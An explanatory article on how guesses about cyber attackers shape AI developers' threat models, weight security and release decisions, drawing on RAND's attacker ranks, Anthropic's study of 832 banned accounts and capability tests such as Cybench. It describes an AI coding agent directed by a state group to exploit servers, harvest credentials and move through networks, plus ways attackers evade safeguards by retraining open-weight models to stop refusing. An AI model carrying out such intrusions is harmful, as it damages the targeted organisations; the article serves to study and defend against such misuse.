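# How guesses about cyber attackers shape the security and release of AI systems

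## What is a threat model, and where do guesses enter it?

A threat model states what someone is protecting, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and which routes they could take. Engineers write threat models for banks, power grids and software, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems now write them too. A developer uses one to decide how much to spend on defence, which employees may access which machines, and whether to release a new system to everyone or only to a few vetted users. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by practitioners, divides the exercise into four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did that well enough.

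Guesses enter a threat model when the team asks what can go wrong. A company can't inspect the people who might attack it the way it can inspect its own machines, and the most capable attackers, many of whom work for states, hide their work. Experts therefore rely on judgement for part of the answer.

### What goes into the account

Threat models have much the same parts, but the vocabulary varies between authors. *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018), a survey for the US Department of Homeland Security, found that approaches define "threat", "attacker" and "attack vector" differently, because their makers had different uses in mind.

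| Part | What it answers | What an AI developer has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What is worth taking or damaging? | Observation |
| Attacker | Who might come? | Guesswork, informed by who has come before |
| Ability | What can they do? | Inference from past intrusions; guesswork about attackers nobody has caught |
| Willingness | Would they bother, and with this target? | Mostly guesswork |
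| Route | How would they get in? | Observation of its own network; inference about flaws it has yet to find |
| Harm | What follows if they succeed? | Inference from tests of the model; guesswork about the attacker's plans |

In May 2025, for example, Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards, the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, with its Claude Opus 4 model. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could not rule that out. For security, the asset to protect was the model's weights, the learned numbers that hold its abilities. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's limits. Weights are files, so a company can list the machines that hold them.

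The attackers are harder to list. *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a policy in which Anthropic named the attackers it meant to withstand: hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, its own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. The policy excluded state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, along with roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level backing. Nobody has a full count of such groups, so "roughly ten" is an expert's estimate, and an outsider cannot tell how good it is. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* took effect on 8 July 2026, but the older list is still a good example of how a guess enters a threat model.

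Ability needs a few terms. A vulnerability is a flaw in a system that could let someone do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method or program that turns a vulnerability into an effect the attacker wants. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor and the wider security community do not yet know of or have not yet mitigated. Attackers often string several exploits into a chain, and the ten or so groups that Anthropic set aside were those able to build new chains out of zero-days. Investigators infer such ability from the traces of past intrusions. The traces come from attackers whom somebody caught, which makes them a poor guide to the rest. (RAND, a US research organisation, ranks ability on a five-step scale, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states.)

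The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2012, bases the likelihood of a deliberate attack on the attacker's capability, intent and targeting. Intent and targeting together make up willingness, which mattered a good deal in Anthropic's list. A state intelligence service was in scope if it attacked many organisations and out of scope if it singled out Anthropic. Its skills may be the same in both cases, but it wants Anthropic's model weights more in the second, and a private company has very little evidence of how much a state wants them.

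Besides attacks over the network, Bodeau and colleagues count physical attack, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and tampering through suppliers as possible routes. In a network intrusion, the attacker usually studies the target, gains a foothold, obtains wider permissions, moves from machine to machine, and finally carries out their goal, which here is copying the weights out. The order matters because, as NIST points out, an attacker can reach some vulnerabilities only after exploiting others, so a defender learns more by studying flaws together than one at a time. A developer can see much of this for itself by mapping its network and paying testers to break in.

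Finally, the harm from a theft depends on what the model can do and what the thief would do with it, and the developer can test only the first.

### AI as target and AI as weapon

In that example the AI system is the target, but it can also be used to attack someone else. The UK government's *A call for views on the cyber security of AI* separates the two, concentrating on cyber risks to AI and leaving aside those that stem from it. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards were divided the same way. Its policy required it to judge its deployment measures by whether they withstood persistent attempts at misuse, and its security by whether it kept non-state attackers away from the model's weights.

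When attackers use an AI system against another organisation, the asset is that organisation's network, and the AI system becomes part of the attacker's ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (February 2026) advises developers on this case. The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the advice came out of discussions among their experts. The advice begins with the kill chain, the sequence of steps an attacker must complete. For this, developers can draw on existing catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of attackers' goals and methods.

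Developers should then write down their assumptions about which tools, skills and resources a successful attack requires, which vulnerabilities are in scope, and what the attackers intend. They should also record how able they assume the different attackers are, from novices up to "advanced persistent threat" groups (skilled, well-funded teams that can stay inside a network for months). Next, the Forum recommends that they work back from the worst outcomes, which they can identify from past disasters such as the NotPetya malware, or through surveys and workshops. Each outcome becomes a scenario with a type of attacker, the flaws and techniques involved, the stages of the attack, and an estimate of the damage.

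Developers can use the scenario to look for bottlenecks, the steps that most hinder attackers today, because AI help would matter most there. Reports on real incidents help identify these steps. Developers should also consider matching each scenario to a test of the model, and they should keep revising the whole account, including its assumptions, as new evidence arrives.

A company can follow every step of this advice and still assume the wrong attacker, but writing the assumption down gives others a chance to notice the mistake. It is unclear how widely developers follow the advice. The Forum reports only that "several" firms have built this kind of threat modelling into their risk management.

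A company can also act on a threat that its formal threat models leave out. According to one security commentator's review, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offensive cyber is not among the four threat models in Anthropic's policy and has no formal rating there, yet it led to more of the changes in the company's August report than any other subject.

A developer relies on the same beliefs about attackers when protecting its model from theft and when deciding who may use it, and one belief can call for more caution in the first case and less in the second. Suppose a developer thinks criminal gangs are highly skilled. Its model weights then need stronger defences, but the case for restricting use of the model is weaker, because skilled gangs have less to gain from an AI assistant. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point about the most advanced groups, which it says may get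 less immediate value from AI tools but could do great harm. If the developer thinks most gangs are unskilled, both conclusions reverse. If a company's security and release teams make conflicting assumptions about these gangs, at least one team is wrong, and the mistake will probably go unnoticed unless both have written their assumptions down.

The two problems are linked because someone who steals a model's weights can also use the model for attacks. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's account of its 2026 rewrite of the policy, says the original rule was that if a model exceeded certain levels of ability, stricter safeguards should follow, for example against both misuse and the theft of weights.

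### How much one assumption matters

NIST asks assessors to estimate how likely an attack is to begin within a given period and how likely it is, once begun, to do harm. Its guide prescribes no formula for combining the two estimates. A small calculation, using only invented figures, shows how sensitive the result can be.

Suppose that attackers make ten attempts to steal a developer's weights in a year, and that each succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others turn out. All ten fail with probability (1 − p)^10, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^10. That is about 40% if p is 5%, and about 89% if p is 20%. Two experts who disagree about whether p is 5% or 20% therefore also disagree about whether the developer is more likely to keep its weights or lose them. To hold the yearly chance to 10%, the developer would need p to be about 1%, and it is hard to see how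 anyone could tell 1% from 5% for a kind of attack that nobody has observed. The number of attempts is also a guess, and doubling it to twenty with p at 5% raises the yearly chance from about 40% to about 64%.

The formula doesn't hold when the attempts depend on one another, as real ones usually do. If all ten rely on the same flaw, they all succeed or all fail, so ten tries at 5% still have only a 5% chance in total. If the attacker instead works through a list of twenty equally likely passwords, one of which is right, each guess has a 5% chance on its own, but ten different guesses have a 50% chance in total. These are the two extremes, so someone who knows only that each of ten attempts has a 5% chance can conclude only that the total is between 5% and 50%.

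Attackers also learn. An attacker whose chance of success starts at 5% and rises by three percentage points after every failure has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, close to the figure for a steady 20% chance per try. NIST calls the broader behaviour "threat shifting". Attackers who meet a defence may wait, choose an easier target, add resources or change their method. Defenders learn too, and an alarm on the first attempt may allow them to prevent the other nine.

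Uncertainty about p can cause a subtler error. Suppose a team thinks p is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. If it averages these to 12.5% and then applies the formula, it gets 74%. It should instead apply the formula to each value and average the results, which gives about 65%. A failed attempt is some evidence that p is the lower value, so the attempts are not independent given what the team knows, even if they would be independent once p was known.

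### Stated guesses and hidden ones

Guessing is still unavoidable, but a guess does less damage when the person making it states it along with its range, the period it covers, the reason for it, and what would change it. NIST recommends much of this, including a rationale for each value so that other experts could reach the same result from the same data. It also cautions that risk assessments are often imprecise and hold only for a limited time.

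Anthropic stated which attackers its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until 14 May 2025, it explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On that date it amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The company logged the change, so outsiders could read it and object.

Other guesses enter a threat model without anyone stating them. An analyst can start from the attackers, the systems or the assets, and Bodeau and colleagues observe that whichever comes first, assumptions about the rest implicitly set the model's scope. In their banking example, a US regulators' handbook describes attackers in a way that leaves out nation-states, and a bank that adopts the handbook also adopts that guess. A single threat rating can also hide a choice. Bodeau, Fabius-Greene and Graubart, in *How Do You Assess Your Organization's Cyber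 Threat Level?*, describe a method by which an organisation matches its defences to its adversary's level of capability, intent and targeting. They concede that many adversaries show a mixture of levels, and organisations differ in how they account for them.

An engineering decision can also contain a guess about attackers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with screening too weak for the purpose. The review *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes the missing filters as a gap the company had not noticed earlier. In effect, the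 system treated everyone on those platforms as trustworthy. If a threat model had stated that assumption, a reviewer could have asked who had checked it. This case concerns biology rather than hacking, but engineers also exempt trusted groups from controls in cyber security.

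## How are attackers ranked, and does rank predict danger?

Analysts rank attackers by ability because the categories used in threat models, such as "criminals" or "foreign states", include attackers of widely differing ability. A criminal can be one person with a downloaded tool or a gang with paid staff, and a defence that stops the first may do little against the second. Several writers on AI security have adopted the scale in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report on how developers could protect their models from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and RAND pairs each with a level of defence that should withstand it.

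People who use such a scale to plan expect higher-ranked attackers to be more dangerous. RAND asked experts what attackers of each rank could do, and their answers fit that expectation. Anthropic later examined accounts it had banned for malicious hacking and found that skill only weakly predicted risk. However, RAND and Anthropic measured different things, and both had the least evidence about the most skilled attackers.

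### The five ranks

RAND describes each rank by the people, time, money and infrastructure behind one operation.

| Rank | People and skill | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | RAND's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One person broadly capable in information security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Lone professionals; able groups on low-priority jobs |
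| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with less expertise | Several months | Up to $1 million (much less for an insider) | Major attack infrastructure without access, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups; disgruntled employees; industrial spies |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people experienced in hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and so on | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups; many intelligence agencies |
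| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Infrastructure and access that a state has built over decades | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The figures are rough upper limits, and RAND treats the ranks as points on a continuum. The budget limit grows tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Within OC5, one operation might cost $20 million and another $1 billion.

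The scale ranks operations rather than organisations. Attacks that a skilled hacker launches at random count as OC1. An intelligence agency usually works at OC4, and RAND thinks the top states can mount more than 100 such operations a year. The same agency works at OC5 for the few targets it wants most. A defender must therefore guess how much the attacker wants the target before assigning a rank, as Anthropic did in its earlier policy.

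RAND acknowledges that attackers vary in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and access, and that its ranking combines all of these into one number. The effect of combining them is clearest in OC3, which puts criminal syndicates and unhappy employees in the same class though they have little in common. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that insiders can do great damage with modest technical ability because of the access they hold. RAND groups them with syndicates because robust defence against either costs about the same, but it admits that the measures only partly overlap. A company that considers only gangs when planning for OC3 could therefore budget enough money but choose the wrong controls.

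*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes rating attackers separately on six attributes, each with its own tiers: technical sophistication, prior domain knowledge, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, financial capacity and time horizon. Developers would fill in the profile before testing a model, much as medical researchers register their analysis before a trial, so that readers of the results know which attacker the developers had in mind. Profiles describe people better than ranks do, but they are harder to put in order. Even three tiers per attribute would give 3^6, or 729, possible profiles, with no general way to decide whether a rich novice outranks a poor expert. RAND wanted a single ranking because companies and policymakers are trying to match more capable models with stronger security, which requires ordering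 attackers by strength. Zhang's list also has no separate entry for access, the quality that makes an insider dangerous.

Other researchers have found the ladder convenient. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses it to define the criminals in its risk scenarios, from an OC1 amateur who commits email fraud to an OC3 syndicate that attacks banks. The ladder appeals partly because it describes attackers with numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) credits RAND with defining the OC2 attacker quantitatively, but notes that the matching defence need only "likely" thwart that attacker, when RAND could have stated a probability.

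### How 32 interviews became 190 scores

The ranks describe attackers' resources. To assess what attackers could do with those resources, RAND's researchers listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine groups that range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. They included a method if they found evidence of real-world use, if several experts testified to real uses that had never become public, or if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely. Scoring each method for each of the five ranks gives 190 scores.

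RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for its report. Fourteen worked at companies that build the most advanced AI, eight of them in information security. Six came from the security industry, four were independent AI experts who had once worked at leading AI organisations, and two specialised in insider threats. The other six, less than a fifth of the panel, held national security posts in government and were the best placed to have seen secret state operations.

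The experts first gave their own estimates. The researchers merged these into draft scores, asked the experts to correct them, and later held in-person workshops where the experts could debate. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, since RAND encouraged them to concentrate on scores they thought wrong. An uncontested score may therefore mean that everyone agreed with it, or that few people looked at it. Seeing a draft score also tends to pull people's judgement towards it, so the feedback rounds may have created some of the agreement they recorded.

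Some experts answered in words or gave ranges, so RAND could not average the answers. It instead calls each published score a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, rounded to a whole number from 1 to 5. RAND set aside claims that conflicted with the record, such as a claim that a type of attacker could not use a route that several attackers of that type had used. This rule mainly removes underestimates of attackers, because a documented attack can refute a claim that the attack is infeasible, but it is hard to imagine a document that would refute a claim that a secret service has a power nobody has observed.

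Each score on the scale covers a range of 20 percentage points. A 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, a 3 means 40% to 60%, and a 5 means more than 80%. Here are a few of the 38 rows.

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software whose owner has not installed an available fix | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Social engineering | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
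| Drawing on a large supply of zero-days | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side-channel attack (reading secrets from signals a machine leaks) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Amateurs (OC1) score above 1 on ten of the 38 routes, attackers at OC2 on 15, at OC3 on 29, at OC4 on 37, and at OC5 on all 38. The largest increase is from lone professionals (OC2) to syndicates and insiders (OC3), for whom bribery, extortion and physical access become realistic. Rank matters less for the most ordinary attacks. The experts give even an amateur a 40% to 60% chance of succeeding through social engineering or unpatched software, so a company that worries only about states will overlook attacks that amateurs could carry out.

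The rise in scores with rank is partly built into the method. RAND defines each rank to include the capacities of every rank below it, so a score can never fall as rank rises. The experts could estimate how steeply feasibility climbs, but they could not report that a lower-ranked attacker does better. Testing whether that happens requires evidence about real attackers from someone who did not assume the ranking.

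### What a score takes for granted

Each score estimates the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with only standard security measures. If the attack route consists of beating a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumes that the target has it. A state that tries repeatedly will have a better overall chance than the score, and each attempt will be less likely to succeed against a developer with strong security.

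The table doesn't give the probability of theft, because an attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even when more steps remain. A score of 4 means a 60% to 80% chance of success. If a theft needs three steps, each with a score of 4, and the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all three is between 22% and 51%.

A score also combines whether the target has the flaw, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to do so despite the cost and risk. RAND gives an armed break-in only a 2 at OC4, even though intelligence agencies have the means to carry one out. Their reluctance must therefore explain much of the low score, and it can change faster than their ability if the target becomes more valuable.

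RAND is less clear about which member of a rank the score describes. Its guide to the scores refers to the member most capable of performing the attack, while the note beneath the table refers to "a single arbitrary actor". The difference is large at OC3, where an arbitrary member might be a clerk or a professional thief. If the most capable member sets each score, the insider may set the score for one attack route and the syndicate the score for another. The OC3 column as a whole would then describe an attacker with both a syndicate's tools and an employee's access. A syndicate that has bribed an employee comes close to that, but most attackers in the rank will be weaker.

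The scores matter because RAND used them to assign defences to security levels. A defence against a given route is introduced at the lowest level whose matching attackers score above 1 on that route. The 20% line therefore matters more than any other on the scale, and a small change of opinion near it can move an expensive measure from one level to another. RAND's own tally shows that cases near the line are easy to get wrong, since its text counts eight routes as infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible higher up, while its table contains nine.

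### Where the experts agreed, and why the scores may be low

The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5. They differed little over familiar digital attacks, such as those using stolen credentials or unpatched software, but a great deal over physical intrusion, supply chains, eavesdropping and human spies. They were especially divided over side-channel attacks and large supplies of zero-days. On attacks specific to AI, most agreed that nobody knew, and they broadly agreed that insiders pose a serious risk. The table gives only one number per cell, so a 3 on which the experts agreed looks the same as a 3 that averages conflicting scores.

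A second panel split along similar lines. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applied RAND's method to a different asset, the techniques and know-how behind AI models. Twenty experts took part in May 2025, ten in person and ten remotely, and eight experts later gave long interviews. The panel largely agreed about defences at the two lowest levels but disagreed about costly physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against leaked signals. Experts with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought this protection essential against states, while some from traditional cyber security doubted that it was necessary or worth the money. Experts may well disagree simply because they have encountered different attackers in their careers, and a larger panel would not settle whose experience is more representative.

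The two panels also differ on the lowest-ranked attackers. In 2024 the experts gave amateurs a 1 for attacks through the outside code that a company builds into its own software. In the later exercise, software supply-chain attacks scored highly at every rank, on the reasoning that the open-source software under most AI development is easy to tamper with. The asset had changed, which may explain part of the gap, and so had the scoring. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe collecting yes-or-no ratings and converting the totals to a five-point scale, so a 3 could mean that half the panel thought an attack was feasible, not that the attack succeeds half the time.

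RAND warns that its 2024 scores may be too low. Its experts can't score attack routes they have never heard of, and states have sometimes used new ones for years or decades before anyone else discovered them. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so anyone who counts only detected operations will consistently underrate the most advanced methods. For some sense of scale, RAND cites press reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a 2020 Pentagon cyber budget of at least $3.7 billion.

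Estimates based on cost can mislead in the same direction, because the decision to attack one more company depends on the marginal cost, which RAND thinks is much lower for groups with standing infrastructure. A state that already owns a working attack on the Chrome browser, for example, can reuse it for very little, even if it cost $500,000 to buy or develop. An analyst who considers only the $500,000 might wrongly conclude that nobody would spend so much on a minor target. Likewise, an analyst who reads the budgets in the OC definitions without the line on infrastructure will underestimate what a state brings to an operation.

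Other assumptions can make the scores too high. RAND assumes a victim with only ordinary security and an attacker who may be the most capable in its class, so the scores are probably too high for a typical criminal group attacking a developer with strong defences. The two kinds of error don't cancel out, because they concern different attackers. The scores are most likely to overrate an average gang and underrate a determined state.

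The scores are also two years old. RAND marked seven attack routes as liable to change very rapidly, including social engineering, password cracking and attacks specific to AI. Discovering zero-days was not among them, and an amateur scored 1 on it. By June 2026, Anthropic was describing its Claude Mythos Preview model as close to the most skilled human researchers at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. RAND defined its ranks by people, time and money, but what an attacker can do with $1,000 and a few days depends on the tools available to buy.

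### What 832 banned accounts showed

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, chose cases with enough detail to classify. For each account, they wrote a summary of what the user had done, extracted the methods, and matched them to entries in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

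They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, using their own formula, ARiES (AI Risk Enablement Score). Up to 35 points reflect the threat: how clear the user's intent was, how technically sophisticated they seemed, what other intelligence existed about them, and how they tried to escape detection. Another 35 reflect vulnerability, which covers how far the model could enable the harm and how risky the interface was. The remaining 30 reflect actual or potential impact. Claude graded the users' sophistication from their prompts and tool use.

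The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others in the same network, but they averaged 56.4 points, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Guru and colleagues identify lateral movement as the strongest single marker of a high-risk user.

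Skill was a poor marker of risk. Guru and colleagues removed sophistication from the risk score, so as not to compare it with itself, and found a correlation of 0.28 between sophistication and the rest of the score. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives the share of variation the relationship accounts for, here about 8%. The number of different techniques a user employed correlated with risk at 0.27, or about 7% of the variation. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors* reports, citing Anthropic's figures, that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. An investigator who saw only the list of techniques would struggle to tell a novice from an expert.

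Anthropic's explanation is that AI now does work that once required training. A novice can ask AI for a credential-stealing tool or a way around antivirus software and get something that a professional would once have had to write. If so, a long list of techniques reflects the AI's ability more than the attacker's, and analysts who judge attackers' skill by the traces of an intrusion will rank some amateurs too high.

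### The campaign that technique counts missed

The most serious case in the data is one Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) dates the first suspicious activity to mid-September 2025. A trade-press account, SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), reports that the attackers had about 30 targets, in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and automated 80% to 90% of the intrusion. Anthropic attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

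The attackers ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on a machine equipped for hacking and connected it to open-source tools for testing network security, so Claude could run the tools, read the results and choose the next step itself. In one intrusion that Guru and colleagues describe, Claude exploited a flaw in a public web server to pass commands into the victim's internal cloud network, collected keys and passwords there, and used them to move from system to system. It then compressed tens of thousands of internal records for download. People set the strategy and directed the final download.

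GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100 and used 30 techniques. The median account used 16, but dozens of medium-risk accounts had profiles comparable to GTG-1002's, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. Sorting the 832 accounts by number of techniques would therefore not have put the most dangerous one at the top. ATT&CK has an entry for each step the group took, but none for having an AI agent link the steps and decide what to do next. Anthropic has begun discussing with MITRE how ATT&CK might cover this.

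RAND's scale would have ranked the group more accurately, but only if somebody knew who it was. State-sponsored groups of this kind belong around OC4, well above the users who only wanted malware. A defender who sees only an intrusion or an unfamiliar account has to infer the rank from behaviour, and in this case the most obvious behavioural measure gave no warning.

The group's tools make the case harder to interpret, because it relied on open-source software and a commercial AI service, neither of which requires a state budget. If the difficult part was the arrangement that let Claude act on its own, other groups could copy it, and an attacker with an OC2 budget might carry out something like an OC4 operation. But the group may also have depended on things Anthropic could not see, such as intelligence about its targets, legal protection at home, or staff able to use what it stole. One campaign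 is not enough to determine which explanation is right, though it does show that the number of techniques is a poor measure of skill or danger.

### How much weight the study can bear

ARiES measures how much an AI system contributed to harmful activity, together with signs of intent and impact, which is different from danger in RAND's sense. A state team that needs little help from Claude could score modestly and still be the attacker most likely to steal a developer's weights. The finding that skill hardly predicts ARiES scores is therefore compatible with RAND's view that skill and resources greatly expand what an attacker can do.

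The sample may also leave out the most and least skilled attackers. It includes only users of one company's models whom that company caught and whose activity it could describe in detail. If highly skilled attackers avoid Claude or hide their purpose, and the least skilled leave too little activity to classify, the study covers only attackers of middling skill. Differences in skill can matter little within that group even if they matter a great deal across all attackers, much as height predicts little about success among professional basketball players.

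Errors in grading would weaken the observed correlation further. Claude had to infer expertise from prompts, and an expert in a hurry may write like a beginner. Under a standard statistical formula, the observed correlation equals the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, if their errors are unrelated. For illustration, if sophistication and the rest of the score each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28. But the errors may well be related, because Anthropic's automated systems helped produce both measures from activity on the same accounts. A shared error, such as treating technical jargon as a sign of both skill and danger, would make the correlation look stronger than it is.

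Guru and colleagues tested how much their ranking depended on Claude's grades by removing sophistication from the score. The six highest-risk accounts kept the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 accounts had a correlation of 0.96, so a mistaken grade would seldom have changed which accounts ranked highest. The test gives little evidence that the other components are sound, because a score with many components should change little when one is removed. Those components include investigators' assessments of impact, and the investigators who assessed GTG-1002 knew it had broken into government systems. Its score of 100 therefore sums up what they had learned and is not a forecast that came true.

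The result for lateral movement is similarly circular. Guru and colleagues list it among the most heavily weighted techniques in their scoring, so users who attempted it were likely to score highly whatever else they did. The weight is reasonable, because someone who moves between machines has already broken in. But the result largely reflects Anthropic's judgement about which activities are dangerous, and independent records of damage would be needed to confirm it.

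Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise from 33% to 56%. To explain the whole rise, detection of the riskier accounts would have to improve about two and a half times relative to detection of the rest. For example, if 500 low-risk and 500 riskier accounts were active in each half-year, and Anthropic caught 200 of the low-risk ones each time, then catching about 100 riskier accounts in the first half-year and 255 in the second would raise their share of the catch from roughly 33% to 56% with no change in the population. A company that was building new detection systems could improve that much in one year, but the improvement is large enough that detection alone is an unconvincing explanation.

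Claude was also changing. Part of the ARiES score depends on how much the model can enable the harm a user requests, so the same person with the same plan could score higher after switching to a better model. The danger would then have risen even though the attackers were the same. Guru and colleagues also noticed users asking for more help inside networks they had already entered, which is harder to attribute to detection. Those shifts were modest. Account discovery rose by 8.9% and phishing fell by 8.6%, while the most common techniques stayed much the same. Because the 832 accounts were a selection, we can't tell from their number whether AI-assisted attackers are becoming more common, though Guru and colleagues say they are.

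### The attackers who leave no record

Anthropic has logs, which are the most detailed evidence of how attackers use AI, according to *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on what defenders can observe. A company that runs a model on its own servers sees every request, and its investigators can often work out the plan behind them. An attacker can prevent this by dividing the work among several companies' models, so that each company sees only a part of it that looks harmless.

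An attacker can also stop using such services and run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on a private machine. The developer then receives no logs. Zhang notes that the developer also can no longer revoke access or update the safety filters, while the user can disable external safeguards and retrain the model to stop refusing requests. Anthropic's study could not have included any of this activity, however skilled or dangerous the attackers were.

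The essay gives three conditions, any one of which would lead attackers away from hosted models: open-weight models offer similar value for money, safeguards on hosted models become too restrictive for an attack, or most attacks don't need the best model available. Zhang cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. That delay matters to an attacker who needs the newest abilities, but much less to an extortionist whose methods worked with last year's model. Attackers can also make up some of the difference by running a weaker model for longer or building better software around it.

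Safeguards may therefore reduce what their makers can see. According to the essay, Anthropic released its Claude Fable 5 model with very restrictive limits on cyber use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports no misuse of Fable or Mythos-class models apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). The safeguards may have worked, attackers may have gone elsewhere, or some attackers may have escaped notice. The report also can't be used to estimate how common each kind of misuse is, because Anthropic says its cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse."

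Other sources fill only part of the gap. Researchers read criminal forums, where sellers advertise AI hacking tools and buyers compare them, but skilled groups rarely discuss their methods there, and much of the advertising is fraudulent or ill-informed. Investigators examine the files and logs an intruder leaves behind. Sometimes they are lucky enough to find direct evidence of AI use. The essay describes how the security firm Gambit Security gained access to an attacker's private servers and found the instructions he had given Claude Code. Usually, though, investigators must infer the use of AI from indirect signs such as inhuman speed, which an attacker can fake or conceal. Many victims never ask for an investigation, and the essay cites a US Department of Justice finding that only 15% of cybercrime reaches law enforcement.

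Most of this evidence also belongs to AI developers and security firms, which decide what to publish. The essay proposes a public exchange where they would pool their findings. It also proposes decoy systems that lure AI-driven attackers and record what they do. Decoys work regardless of where the attacker's model runs, although careful state attackers may never touch one.

If the most capable attackers are the first to leave hosted models, the remaining accounts will look less and less sophisticated. A developer might then record fewer high-risk users each year and conclude that the threat was receding, when the most capable attackers had only moved to machines it could not monitor.

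## How is an AI system's ability to attack measured?

Even though attackers can stay out of its logs, a developer can test its own model, including before anyone else has used it. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model an attacking task in a controlled environment and check whether it succeeds. The hard part is judging how much of a real attack the task contains. Knowledge questions contain very little, capture-the-flag puzzles contain more, tests on flaws from real software contain more still, and cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps, contain the most.

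For tests that involve more than answering questions, testers connect the model to a scaffold, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. A model with a scaffold is called an agent, and it can use the result of each attempt to choose what to try next.

### Questions and puzzles

In a knowledge test, a system answers questions about computer security and is graded against an answer key. Such tests are cheap to run but show little about whether a model can use what it knows. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in *Cybench* when they divided hacking puzzles into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview earned 46.8% of the credit for the smaller questions, the most of eight models, but solved only 10% of the puzzles when it wasn't given those questions.

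Cybench tests AI agents on 40 capture-the-flag puzzles from four professional-level competitions, covering areas such as cryptography, web security and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). For each puzzle, the agent receives a short description, some files, and a Linux machine with security tools. Often it also has access to a server with a flaw. Exploiting the flaw reveals a secret string called the flag. The agent passes if it submits the flag or if the flag appears in its output, so a program can do the marking.

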